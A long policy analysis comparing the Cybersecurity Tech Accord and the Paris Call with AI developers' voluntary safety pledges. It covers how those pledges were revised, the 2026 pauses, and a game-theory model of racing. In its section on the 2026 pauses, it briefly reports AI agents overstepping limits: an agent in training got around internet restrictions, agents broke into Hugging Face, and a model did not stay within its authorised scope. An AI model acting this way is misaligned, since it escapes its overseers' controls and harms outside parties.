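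Russia, China and others also want a UN treaty on ICT security. The Tech Accord, the coalition of companies that grew out of Smith's campaign, also opposes this treaty because it expects it to give governments sweeping powers over the internet and data. In April 2026 it published an article about the treaty titled "Trick or Treaty". Smith's call for binding law left open who would write it, and the governments keenest on a treaty want one that Microsoft and its allies could not support.

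The association concedes that democratic governments and industry have failed to offer an alternative agenda. It is now drafting one called the Blueprint for Global Cyber Stability. Ideas for it include an agreed minimum list of critical infrastructure sectors, common procedures for reporting software flaws across borders, and an emergency response team in every country. These aims are useful and fairly modest, and none would require a state to refrain from an attack.

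### What companies signed in April 2018

Thirty-four companies launched the Cybersecurity Tech Accord at the RSA Conference in April 2018, fourteen months after Smith's speech. Besides Microsoft they included Facebook and, as Tech Observer lists, Cisco, HP, Nokia, Oracle, Dell, Symantec and Trend Micro. They made four commitments, which still stand:

1. Stronger defence: to protect all users and customers everywhere, whoever attacks them and for whatever reason, and to make security a priority in product design.
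2. No offence, or "no offense" in the original spelling: to oppose cyberattacks on innocent citizens and enterprises, to guard products against tampering, and not to help governments launch such attacks.
3. Capacity building: to give customers and developers the information and tools they need to protect themselves, and to support governments and civil society in doing the same.
4. Collective response: to work with one another and with researchers on reporting flaws, sharing information about threats and recovering from attacks.

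Another of the April 2017 papers, Microsoft's *A Tech Accord to protect people in cyberspace*, had proposed a stricter text:

| Subject | Microsoft's draft, 2017 | Text that companies signed, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Helping governments attack | No help in attacking any customer's systems, anywhere | No help in attacks on "innocent citizens and enterprises" |
| Security of products | No help for governments that want to exploit or undermine mass-market products | Protection of products against tampering and exploitation |
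| Repairs | Patches for all users at the same time | A general promise to try to protect all users |
| Trade in software flaws | No trafficking in flaws for offensive purposes | Cooperation on disclosing flaws, without a promise about trade |

The changes made the accord easier to sign. A company that charges extra to repair old products could accept the 2018 text but would have had trouble with the draft. The word "innocent" also allows a company to help a government attack a criminal gang, or arguably an enemy's army.

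The Cybersecurity Tech Accord had grown to 150 companies by 2026, according to its latest annual report. *The Positive Agenda for Global Cybersecurity*, an undated Tech Accord document, gives a figure of over 160, so the association may have lost members or may count them differently. About 60 per cent of members are from North America and 30 per cent from Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Only 5 per cent are from the Asia-Pacific region, where much of the world's hardware comes from.

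Apple, Amazon and Google did not sign the Tech Accord in 2018, and neither did any Chinese or Russian company. The specialist AI developers also seem to be missing. The Tech Accord's account of Project Glasswing identifies Cisco and Microsoft as signatories but not Anthropic, Amazon, Apple or Google, which also took part. This evidence is indirect, since the account does not claim to list every member. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has joined either. The signatories do include Microsoft and Facebook's parent, Meta, which both build AI models.

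The accord has no inspector, complaints procedure or penalty. The founders promised to report publicly on their progress. The association publishes a report most years, but it covers joint statements, events and campaigns rather than whether each company has kept its commitments. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* asked early on whether signatories would change their contracts and terms of service to match the accord, and how they would respond to government pressure.

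Disclosure is the part outsiders can check most easily. The Tech Accord's website has a page on its members' vulnerability disclosure policies, which tell researchers how to report a flaw. A reader can see whether a company has such a policy, but has no similar way to find out whether the company refused a spy agency's request.

### Has "no offense" changed?

In November 2017, as the campaign for the treaty reached the UN in Geneva, Smith wanted companies to pledge that they would "not help any government attack anyone anywhere", according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft's Smith Adds Cyber Red Cross To His Digital Geneva Convention Call* (2017). The pledge that companies signed five months later covered only attacks on the innocent. But in April 2025 the Cybersecurity Tech Accord described its members as committed "to not participate in offensive cyber operations", without limiting that commitment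 to attacks on the innocent.

The difference began to matter in 2026, when the US government started asking companies to help with offensive cyber operations. A national strategy published in March promised them incentives to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks. The Strategist's *Washington’s 2026 cyber strategy normalises offensive operations* argues that the strategy makes attacks a routine tool of policy, although American practice had been moving that way since 2018.

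On 12 August President Trump signed a memorandum that goes further, setting up a programme under which vetted American security companies may spy on foreign cybercrime groups and disrupt or destroy their systems. Mondaq's *Navigating The New Presidential Memorandum On Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* explains that the Justice and Homeland Security departments must approve and supervise each company's operations, and had 60 days to write the procedures. The memorandum does not allow companies to hack back on their own initiative. It also bars operations likely to kill or seriously injure people, according to the Greek newspaper Proto Thema, which reported in August that nobody yet knew which companies, if any, would take part.

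Under the programme, companies take over some of the work of building and running operations, but the state still makes the decision.

The day before, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord had published its *Statement on the risks of escalating offensive cyber postures*. The statement warns that making offensive operations easier to use will encourage governments to keep software flaws secret, and that AI leaves less time for human judgment before a reprisal. It reaffirms that companies should defend users and "not conduct offensive cyber operations or vigilante retaliation". It recommends that governments instead use prosecutions, extradition, asset freezes and sanctions more consistently.

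But the same statement distinguishes three activities: defence inside systems that a company owns or has permission to protect, private hack back, and disruption led by a government with clear legal authority. It says the third "may include lawfully bounded private-sector technical assistance". The statement does not rule out company action that affects systems beyond the company's own, but calls for a separate legal assessment and safeguards in such cases.

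A signatory that joined the American programme could therefore argue that it was giving limited help to a lawful operation against criminals, who are not innocent. This argument would have been harder to make under Microsoft's 2017 draft, which barred help in attacking any customer's systems, because criminals who rent servers or buy software are customers too.

The association has not welcomed the programme. In October it ran a series of four articles on offence. The first, *Going on the Offensive* (Tan, 2026), repeats the "no offense" principle and lists the association's worries about companies that act as operational arms of a state, including who would be liable for mistakes and whether foreign customers would still trust them. A hospital in Brazil, for example, might hesitate to buy software from a firm that also breaks into computers for the US government.

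A week later Bogaciov argued against hack back on practical grounds. Attackers often work through other people's hijacked machines, so a company that strikes back may hit an innocent organisation and start a cycle of retaliation. She quoted Manfred Boudreaux-Dehmer, formerly NATO's chief information officer, who wants offensive operations to "remain the responsibility of governments and authorized state institutions". Government approval does not remove the danger of hitting the wrong machine, though a government may have better intelligence.

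The last two articles in the series are titled "Defense Alone Is No Longer Enough" and "Restraint is only the beginning", and the Cybersecurity Tech Accord dates them to 22 and 30 October. These titles are weak evidence of a change of policy, particularly since Tan had announced that the series would include the views of a former NATO cyber leader.

The written promise has not changed since 2018, but the main worry has. In 2017 Smith was mostly concerned that governments would attack companies' customers and ask the companies to help. By 2026 the association was devoting much of its effort to keeping private companies from retaliating, and it accepted that governments may use offensive capabilities in exceptional, lawful and proportionate operations. Microsoft had partly accepted this in 2017, when it called for precise weapons rather than a complete ban.

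Microsoft has also joined the new Cyber Operations Policy Coalition, according to Digital Watch's *New Washington initiative targets legal frameworks for collective cyber defence*. A Washington law firm's policy centre set up the group to work on legal frameworks for collective defence with companies, think tanks and officials. Microsoft can belong to a policy group without taking part in attacks, and it may want to argue for strict limits. Whether any signatory joins the American programme, and whether the other members object, would be a better test of the principle.

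### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron of France launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace on 12 November 2018, with Microsoft among its most active supporters. Its signatories agree to work together on nine principles:

1. prevent attacks that cause serious or indiscriminate harm to people and critical infrastructure, and help victims recover;
2. protect the "public core" of the internet, the shared systems that keep it running;
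3. help to prevent foreign interference in elections through hacking;
4. prevent the theft of intellectual property for commercial advantage;
5. stop the spread of malicious software and harmful practices;
6. make digital products secure throughout their life and supply chain;
7. promote good security habits, or "cyber hygiene", for everyone;
8. take steps to prevent private hack back;
9. promote the international norms of responsible behaviour.

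Several of the Paris Call's principles overlap with Smith's clauses for states, but without the obligations. Smith wanted governments not to attack hospitals, whereas signatories of the Call agree to cooperate in preventing harm. The Call also does not ask governments to report the software flaws they find. Its commitments are weaker because a foreign ministry, a bank and a university must all be able to sign it, and a bank or a university can promise to help but cannot promise to restrain an army.

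About 50 states and several hundred companies and other organisations supported the Call at the start. The list later grew to roughly 80 states, 700 companies and 390 civil society groups, plus some local governments and public bodies. Early supporters included Google, which had stayed out of the Tech Accord, and Kaspersky, a Russian security company. Russia itself has never joined, nor have China, Iran and North Korea.

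The first Trump administration did not sign the Paris Call. Vice President Kamala Harris announced American support in Paris in November 2021, three years after the launch. The Call's supporters then included the state with probably the strongest offensive cyber capability, but joining did not require the United States to change any law or close any programme.

The hack-back principle is the Call's most important principle for the American plans of 2026. Supporters promise to take steps to stop private actors from hacking back "for their own purposes or those of other non-State actors". This wording does not cover a company that attacks for a government's purposes, so it is compatible with the August memorandum, under which companies would work under federal direction. The proposed letters of marque would be less clearly compatible, since a licence holder might choose its own targets and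 try to recover its own losses.

The Paris Call was busiest between 2020, when six working groups were announced, and November 2021, when they reported on subjects such as supply-chain security, measuring stability in cyberspace and access for non-state groups to UN talks. France has since put much of its effort into the Pall Mall Process on commercial hacking tools, which covers the Call's fifth principle in more detail. The Call remains a reference point, and the Tech Accord cited it in its August 2026 statement opposing hack back. But the Call doesn't require supporters to report their progress, so its long list of supporters is little evidence of how many are acting on it.

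### Companies as norm entrepreneurs

Political scientists use the term "norm entrepreneur" for an actor that tries to persuade others to adopt a new rule of conduct. The usual examples are campaigners, such as those against slavery or landmines. Microsoft is an odd example because it makes the products under attack and sells to the governments it is trying to persuade.

*Unpacking cyber norms*, by Louise Marie Hurel and Luisa Cruz Lobato (2018), is a case study of Microsoft that covers both its proposals and its practical security work. It concludes that companies can promote norms in their own right as well as follow rules made by states. Part of Microsoft's influence comes from its daily work against hackers, which gives it knowledge that diplomats lack.

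*Big Tech Hits the Diplomatic Circuit* (Robert Gorwa and Anton Peez, 2020) traces Microsoft's campaign up to the Tech Accord and treats it as a mixture of norm entrepreneurship and ordinary policy advocacy. The two are hard to separate from outside, because a company might sign the same accord to reduce attacks on civilians or to reduce the blame it gets for its software.

Nancy Ayer Fairbank's *The state of Microsoft?* (2019) treats the company's initiatives as a test of how far a corporation can take part in making international norms. She credits Microsoft with a real role in starting and spreading ideas, but states still have to accept them. That matches what happened to the treaty and helps to explain why Microsoft was glad to have a French president launch the Paris Call.

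In *Digital Switzerlands*, the law professor Kristen Eichensehr (2019) reads Smith's metaphor as claiming both that large technology companies are on a par with governments and that they are in some sense neutral. She finds some merit in both claims and describes a triangular relationship among companies, governments and users, in which a company may side with its users against a government or with a government against an attacker. She also warns that a company anxious to look neutral may do nothing when a government attacks its users, and that nobody elected these companies to protect users.

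All four studies appeared within about three years of Smith's speech. They explain how Microsoft gained a hearing and why it wanted one. None measured whether states attacked less often as a result, and three focus on one unusually active company, so their findings may not apply to other companies.

Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink suggested in 1998 that a norm rarely spreads by itself until about a third of all states have adopted it. The Paris Call has passed that threshold, since its 80 or so state supporters are about 40 per cent of UN members. But they added that some states are critical, because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. For a norm against destructive cyberattacks, these surely include Russia and China.

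### What changed in UN texts, companies and states

The eleven UN norms date from 2015, before all three initiatives, and no new ones have followed. The Paris Call may have influenced the language around the norms by helping to carry one phrase to the UN. In 2021 the UN's first Open-Ended Working Group expressed concern about attacks that affect elections or the "general availability or integrity" of the internet, and the Call uses almost the same words about the internet. But a commission of experts set up by the Dutch government and two research institutes had already proposed that wording in 2017, a year before the Call.

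Of all national policies, the charter of the US Vulnerabilities Equities Process most clearly matches Smith's demands. It came out seven months after Microsoft asked for a clear policy, but WannaCry and the NSA leaks had put far more pressure on the government than a policy paper could.

Companies have done much of what the Tech Accord recommends, including publishing disclosure policies, sharing information about attackers and suing spyware firms, but most had commercial reasons to do so anyway. Comparing signatories with similar companies that didn't sign would help show whether the accord changed their behaviour. Google weakens the case that it did, because it runs one of the best-known teams for finding and reporting zero-days without having signed.

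*The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. In September 2025, after a review, Microsoft disabled some of the unit's services because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The case shows that a company can refuse a military customer, although journalists had to discover the use first. Microsoft relied on its own terms rather than the Tech Accord, which covers cyberattacks and has no explicit rule on surveillance.

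The record of states is discouraging. Russia launched NotPetya four months after Smith's speech, according to the American and British governments, and attacked Viasat's satellite network in 2022. Russia never signed the Paris Call, so neither attack broke a commitment under it. The Call's supporters have not clearly shown restraint either, and several governments that signed it have adopted more offensive cyber strategies.

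The Tech Accord rates the state of international cybersecurity each year on a "thermometer". The 2026 reading was 95 degrees Celsius, just below the boiling point, which represents extensive cyber warfare. The 2025 reading was higher, but the association has since changed the scale and thinks the situation has become worse. The readings are based on the judgment of interested experts rather than on measurement, and they could not show how many attacks there would have been without the three initiatives.

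Evidence that these initiatives restrain governments is hard to get, because governments do not announce the operations they decide against. It is also hard to tell whether companies take the Tech Accord's "no offense" pledge seriously. The best proof would be a company's refusal to help with a secret operation, but the company would usually be forbidden to disclose the request.

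## Pledges by AI developers, and whether the cyber pledges are a model for them

A company that joins the Cybersecurity Tech Accord promises not to help governments launch cyberattacks on innocent people. Most members sell software, equipment or security services, and they can keep selling them. Both this promise and those made by AI developers are voluntary commitments, which no law obliges a company to make or keep. But AI developers give up more, because they have promised to test, guard and sometimes hold back their main product.

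A developer that holds back a finished model loses sales and must still pay for its chips. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who controls the pace of frontier AI, cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them lasting years. Anthropic is also preparing to list its shares, and investors who paid for fast growth will not welcome a long pause.

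The AI promise also achieves more than the cyber one if companies keep it. Russian military hackers do not need help from the Tech Accord's members, but if the few leading developers all held back a dangerous new capability, nobody could use it until somebody else built it.

### What the developers promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, set out the terms, under which companies would:

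- have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangers, which the industry calls red-teaming, and share information about risks with governments and other companies;
- protect unreleased weights from theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws;
- label pictures and sound made with AI, and report publicly on what their models can and cannot do;
- research the risks to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

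The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, which left out GPT-4. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. None of the eight commitments required a company to hold back a model, regardless of its test results.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, went further. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework setting out the thresholds at which it would consider a model's risks intolerable and how it would stay below them. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. This is the clearest promise to stop in any of the joint pledges, although each company set its own thresholds.

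In August 2026 OpenAI organised an open letter calling for a worldwide effort on cyber defence. According to SecurityWeek's *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge*, nearly 130 organisations signed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and many security firms. The signatories want every organisation to fix its most dangerous weaknesses first, and governments to pay for the defence of essential services that cannot afford it. They also want frontier developers to give poorly funded defenders money, practical help and access to models.

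OpenAI added three promises of its own. It would subsidise access to its Daybreak cyber models for public bodies, non-profits, open-source maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure. It would let companies test their defences with its models through authorised partners, and it would keep publishing security tools and findings. These promises may help hospitals a good deal, but they expand the use of OpenAI's products instead of limiting it.

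The newest pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. President Trump signed it with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives its formal title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The one-page text, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarises, commits each company to four layers of control:

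1. Internal controls monitor what models can do during training and use, particularly in cyber, biology and chemistry, and keep them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company also checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of reports and makes sure that somebody acts on them.

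Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and, to some extent, how it is tested.

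When officials met the six signatories again on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

The government's Super Intelligence Force should report at about the same time. If it recommends making the Accord law or keeping it voluntary, it will have almost no record of audits to base that on.

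### How well companies have kept their word

Wang and colleagues turned the 2023 White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence from 16 companies up to the end of 2024. Two researchers independently answered every question for each company. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 answers and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

The companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple scored 13 per cent, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

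Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average for this commitment as both 17 per cent and 22.9 per cent, and the lower figure fits the individual scores it reports. A zero may only mean that a company published nothing on the subject, and companies have good reason to withhold security details that could help attackers. Some high scores are just as hard to interpret. The average for labelling AI-made pictures and sound was 92 per cent, partly because companies that make neither passed automatically.

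The study also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, for example, but they might have done so anyway because it is also advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared private information with the government, which they did through their testing agreements.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve frameworks that companies had published under the Seoul commitments, using 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Six other signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), had published none. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent,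 so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low scores.

These scores rate documents, so a careful company that writes little down would score badly, while a careless one with a good drafter could score well. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, also helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third.

No framework scored above 50 per cent for its promise to stop. xAI wrote that it "may" shut a system down if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". Meta would stop only if its model "uniquely" enabled a catastrophe, so it could go ahead once a rival's model was equally dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic also had clauses that let them take rivals' weaker safeguards into account. Such clauses can let the least careful developer lower the standard for the others.

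Companies can also change the standard after testing a model against it. xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds, which its Grok 4 model exceeded on cyber tests in July 2025. The final version, published that August, left those thresholds out.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traces 710 commitments through twelve framework revisions at seven developers. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 230, or 75 per cent, weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The developers also added 173 new commitments. Where they published an account of a revision, it omitted 30 per cent of the changes and described another third only vaguely.

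Zhu coded the changes with the help of Claude models, and no second person independently checked the coding. Other models gave slightly different percentages but the same overall direction.

The most important of these revisions was Anthropic's. The company had committed to pausing the training of more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

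Zhu counts 56 commitments that Anthropic weakened, removed or moved in that revision, four that it strengthened and 26 that it added. Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening promises that bound only itself. But it did not publish a marked-up copy, although it did for five other revisions, and its explanation left out some changes, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

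Anthropic changed its pause promise publicly, which is better than breaking it in secret. Still, other companies and governments cannot plan much around a promise that a company can withdraw when it becomes burdensome. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in AI governance, criticizes labs for revising their commitments unilaterally and never having to justify safety decisions before any outside forum. California can now fine large developers for violating their own frameworks, but a developer may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.

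### The pauses of 2026

Developers did hold back several times later that year, mostly after something had gone wrong. *Path to Astra* describes OpenAI's August pauses, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes Anthropic's.

OpenAI also paused training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models after an agent in training got around internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot on 20 September, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Later that month it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

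| Restraint | Likely cost | Who could check | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and delays its largest planned run, August | Some weeks of progress | OpenAI, and perhaps the cloud companies that own the chips | Anthropic also paused some training, after incidents of its own |
| Anthropic halts outside cyber tests and pauses riskier training for several weeks, August | Some weeks of progress in one area | Anthropic, and its testing partners for the tests | OpenAI had already paused |
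| OpenAI pauses tool-based work with its most capable models, September | Possibly large, since agents need tools | OpenAI, and perhaps the cloud companies | Google announced a new frontier model on 30 September |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October | Sales of an upgrade, while GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale | Anyone, for the release; only OpenAI, for use by its staff | Google limited early access to its new model |

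The shelved release is the best evidence here that a developer will give up revenue for safety. It is weaker evidence that the Seoul promise works, because OpenAI had other reasons to be careful after its agents broke into Hugging Face and a senator opened an investigation. OpenAI also decided by itself when each pause began and what would end it.

On 12 September Dario Amodei called for a more general slowdown in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the labs, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and, eventually, cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

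Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also voiced support, according to the economists Fudenberg and Koh in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to back international work on the tools needed for pacing. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies from competition. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

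Anthropic and OpenAI therefore agreed to let outsiders see more of their work, and neither promised a particular speed.

### When a promise depends on rivals

A small example shows why a company might support a slowdown and still refuse to slow down alone. Suppose two companies compete for a market worth 100. If they move at the same speed, each gets 50. If one races while the other paces itself, the racer gets 80 and the other 20. A disaster would leave both with nothing, and its probability is 10 per cent if both pace, 30 per cent if one races and 40 per cent if both race. Multiplying each share by the chance of avoiding disaster gives the average result:

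| | Company B paces | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A paces** | A gets 45, B gets 45 | A gets 14, B gets 56 |
| **Company A races** | A gets 56, B gets 14 | A gets 30, B gets 30 |

Company A earns more by racing, whatever B does. If B paces, A earns 56 by racing and 45 by pacing. If B races, A earns 30 by racing and 14 by pacing. The same is true of B, so both race and earn 30 each, although each would earn 45 if both paced. If A keeps a promise to pace while B races, A earns 16 less and the danger falls only from 40 to 30 per cent.

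Now suppose a law lowers the payoff from racing by 20, to 36 if the rival paces and 10 if the rival races. Pacing is then better in both cases, so both companies pace. If the law applies only to A, A paces, B races, and A ends up with 14. American developers fear this result if their government restrains them and China does not restrain its own companies.

The answer changes if the danger is greater. Suppose one racer raises the chance of disaster to 50 per cent and two racers raise it to 60. A company now earns less by racing than by pacing if its rival paces (40 compared with 45), but still earns more by racing if its rival races (20 compared with 10). Each company will therefore pace as long as it trusts the other to do the same, and a promise that both can check may be enough without a fine. If two racers made disaster 90 per cent likely, each company would pace even against a racing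 rival, since racing would earn only 5 compared with 10 from pacing.

Fudenberg and Koh find a similar pattern in a more realistic model, in which two firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. Only racing is stable when the danger is low, either racing or pacing can be stable when it is intermediate, and only pacing is stable when it is high.

In this model, pacing is also harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This supports Amodei's proposal for evaluators inside the labs. But companies act on how much danger they believe there is, so an executive who thinks the risk is low will still race. Companies in the model also count only their own losses.

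Some risks fall mainly on the careless company, which makes the problem easier to solve. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a race game in which unsafe development moves a company forward 1.5 steps per round and safe development moves it one. The unsafe choice pays more in every round, but it raises the chance that the company, though not its rival, loses all its winnings at the end. A leaked customer database is a risk of this kind, whereas a model that escapes human control could harm everyone.

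*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how a common rule would change a race between three AI labs. It covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that outperforms human scientists in every field. This period would last 18 months if the labs raced and 69 months under a common rule, and the rule would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to about 4 per cent. A lab that slowed down alone would achieve only part of this effect, because its rivals would slow only part of the way.

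Gan applies the model to the White House Accord and concludes that the Accord would not slow the race, since it leaves every lab free to choose its speed. Audits might lead labs to put more effort into safety. But even if all three labs had to spend a quarter of their computing on safety, up from 5 per cent, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall only to about 54 per cent.

These numbers are illustrative. The 75 per cent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of competition so that labs would choose to put half their computing into research. The model therefore assumes a fast race, and Gan uses it to study what would slow that race. It gives some reason to prefer a common rule to restraint by a single lab, but no independent evidence of how dangerous AI is.

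The pauses of 2026 show that developers sometimes slow down even when no rule binds their rivals. A pause of a few weeks may harm a developer less than another incident would. The payoff table better describes longer restraint, which could cause a company to lose its place at the frontier. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its new policy, which ties a pause to the company's lead.

### Private certifiers

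*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a system between voluntary pledges and government regulation. The government would authorise and oversee several private bodies, and a developer could choose to have one of them certify that it met a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims (civil lawsuits over harm) when customers misused their models.

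Ball argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly and that competing certifiers could try different methods. The certifiers would examine each developer as a whole, including models it kept for internal use, because developers now change individual models almost weekly. A certifier could also pass safety information between developers, who might break competition law if they shared it directly.

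Unlike the White House Accord, this proposal rewards companies for taking part and gives the government a say in who examines them. One objection is that developers would choose the most lenient certifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the mortgage securities they sold, and the US government's inquiry later called the agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown". Ball expects this objection and includes safeguards to stop certifiers from competing on leniency. These would work only if officials could recognise a lax certifier, and the government already has trouble judging the developers themselves.

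Developers could also take less care if they face fewer lawsuits. Ball limits this problem by protecting them only against suits over misuse by customers. Hugging Face, for example, could still sue OpenAI over the July intrusion, because no customer was involved.

Developers could also stay outside Ball's scheme, which makes it weaker than the licences Yoshua Bengio asked the Security Council for. Ball mistrusts that much central power, so the choice between the two depends partly on whether a bad regulator seems more dangerous than no regulator. His scheme would also slow a race only if certifiers required developers to slow down and the legal protection was valuable enough. In the payoff table, the protection would have to be worth more than 16 to keep a company pacing against a racing rival.

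### What carries over from cyber

OpenAI's cyber defence letter is the closest AI developers have come to copying the Tech Accord. It overlaps with much of what the Tech Accord promises on defence, capacity building and collective response, but SecurityWeek's account of the letter mentions no counterpart to the "no offense" promise, which is the hardest to transfer to AI.

Microsoft can refuse to write an exploit for a government and still sell Windows, but the hacking skill of Anthropic's Mythos model is part of its programming skill and so is harder to withhold separately. A developer can instead promise to report the flaws its models find, vet customers and close attackers' accounts. Anthropic has done all three, though some attackers still got through and its safeguards blocked some defenders.

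Brad Smith's pledge also did not have to cover attacks that nobody ordered, like the July intrusion. For AI, a "no offense" pledge has to include control over what the product does by itself. The White House Accord's rule against models hacking into other systems is a better starting point than the Tech Accord's wording, though developers will first have to show that they can comply with it.

The cyber pledges' neutrality between governments does not transfer well to AI developers either. A developer cannot promise to protect customers everywhere if its home state can cut off foreign users, as the June order on Fable 5 did. Developers also take sides by choice. Anthropic stopped selling to companies under majority Chinese ownership in 2025, and *Who Can Say No?* notes that Amodei regards the perceived need to stay ahead of China as a limit on pacing. A narrower neutrality might be possible,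 in which developers warn any country whose hospitals or power grid their models could endanger.

The Tech Accord benefits from open membership because each company that joins can make its own customers safer, whatever the others do. Extra signatures add less to an AI pledge when a frontier company is missing. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign the Seoul commitments, and the signatures of Cohere and Naver do not make up for their absence. A long list of signatories can also make the promises vaguer. Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring commitments to each company's role, because the White House had asked companies that mostly do not develop models to protect model weights. A pledge on the pace of training would need perhaps a dozen signatories and terms precise enough for an outsider to test.

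Having states sign alongside companies could help AI pledges more than it helped cyber pledges. Governments were needed in the Paris Call because they carry out many of the attacks, but signing committed them to little. An AI pledge needs governments to hold the companies to it. They could also protect developers from competition law, which might otherwise treat an agreement among rivals to slow down as an illegal restriction on supply. Trump's signature on the White House Accord neither binds the companies nor gives them that protection. A government that signed the next pledge could promise to introduce a law, or make its own purchases depend on a satisfactory audit.

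The part of the cyber pledges that best suits AI is the appeal to states for binding rules. Unlike Smith's treaty, the rules that OpenAI and Anthropic ask for would mostly bind the companies themselves and their competitors, so a legislature can impose them without restricting its own spies. The rules could also favour large companies over small ones, so Congress should not leave the drafting to the developers. An American law would also leave DeepSeek and Alibaba unbound unless China passed a similar one, and in the payoff example, a company keeps racing if the fine applies only to its competitor.
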